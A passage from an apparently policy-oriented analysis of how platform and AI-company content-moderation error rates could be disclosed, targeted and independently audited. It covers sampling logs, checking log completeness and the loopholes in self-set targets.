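- the number of those same decisions that the company reversed, and the number of confirmed misses
- the target, the date the company set it, whether it applies to this group or is only a long-run goal, and a statement that it doesn't depend on appeal outcomes
- the source of every accuracy figure
- the share of reversals and confirmed misses assumed not to be real errors, and the share at which a finding would fail
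- a rule, fixed beforehand, for when the data are too thin to show anything
- the result, as a finding, no finding or uninformative

Companies already publish much of the information about decisions and reversals, or could do so easily. The target is the main addition.

To discourage lax targets, Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring a company to publish the target its staff work toward and to explain any change. This would help only if someone could inspect the company's internal targets. Otherwise, the company could publish a lax target while keeping a strict one for its staff.

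Reporting could also become burdensome. The template has 15 main categories of prohibited content, so a separate target for each category in each language would mean 360 targets. Auditing 1,500 removals for each target would take 540,000 reviews. Agarwal and colleagues would require targets only where there are enough decisions for the check to be informative, and would have companies report how much of their moderation the targets cover. Small languages, where reporting is already weakest, would often have no target.

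A company could also change what the target covers. Suppose it promises that at most 3% of removals will be wrong. In its main languages, 2% of 900,000 removals are wrong, and in its other languages, 20% of 100,000 are wrong. Overall, 3.8% are wrong, so the company misses its target. If it limits the target to its main languages, it meets the target with an error rate of 2%. The definition of what the target covers therefore has to be public and fixed along with the target.

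All three proposers work for Meta, whose platforms have to file these reports. Their proposal would put Meta at risk of failing publicly, which counts against a purely self-interested motive. But it is also convenient for a large platform, because it uses existing records, lets the company choose the method and can miss a bad filter when few people appeal. They oppose a mandatory method because, they argue, a flawed one would be worse than several disclosed ones. That concern is reasonable, but without a mandatory method companies can keep using test data like those behind the recall figures above.

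### What an evaluator inside the company could check

According to Zornetta (2026), those who demand verification assume that transparency reports can guide public policy only if there is a reliable way to check them. Article 37 of the Act requires very large platforms to undergo independent audits, which could test an error rate directly but don't necessarily do so. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, Ernst & Young's 2024 audit of Instagram flagged problems in how the platform logged its decisions but did not fully reconcile the database with the reports.

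An evaluator with access to an AI company's logs could check its published error rate much more thoroughly. Suppose the company claims that 2% of its filter's blocks are wrong. The evaluator draws 500 blocks at random from the logs, has independent experts judge them, and finds 25 wrong. The 95% interval is about 3% to 7%, so the claim is very unlikely to be true for the blocks in those logs. The experts have to apply the company's written policy, since otherwise they and the company might only be disagreeing about the rules.

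The evaluator also has to know that the log is complete. One way to check is to send test requests that should trigger the filter, then look for them in the log. To check the company's appeal figures, the evaluator could trace each reversal back to the original block. For Anthropic's bans, this would show how many of the 42,000 reversals in early 2026 concerned bans from 2025. The evaluator could also re-judge a sample of the reversals.

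An outside evaluator would find misses as hard to count as the company does. But the evaluator could check which cases the company used to calculate recall, and whether they included anything the filter had allowed.

These checks depend on the terms and timing of access. If the company chooses which blocks the evaluator sees, the sample is no longer random. If the company can veto publication, the public will see only the results it likes. Anthropic normally deletes Fable 5 traffic after 30 days, so an evaluator who arrives later would find few of the original conversations.
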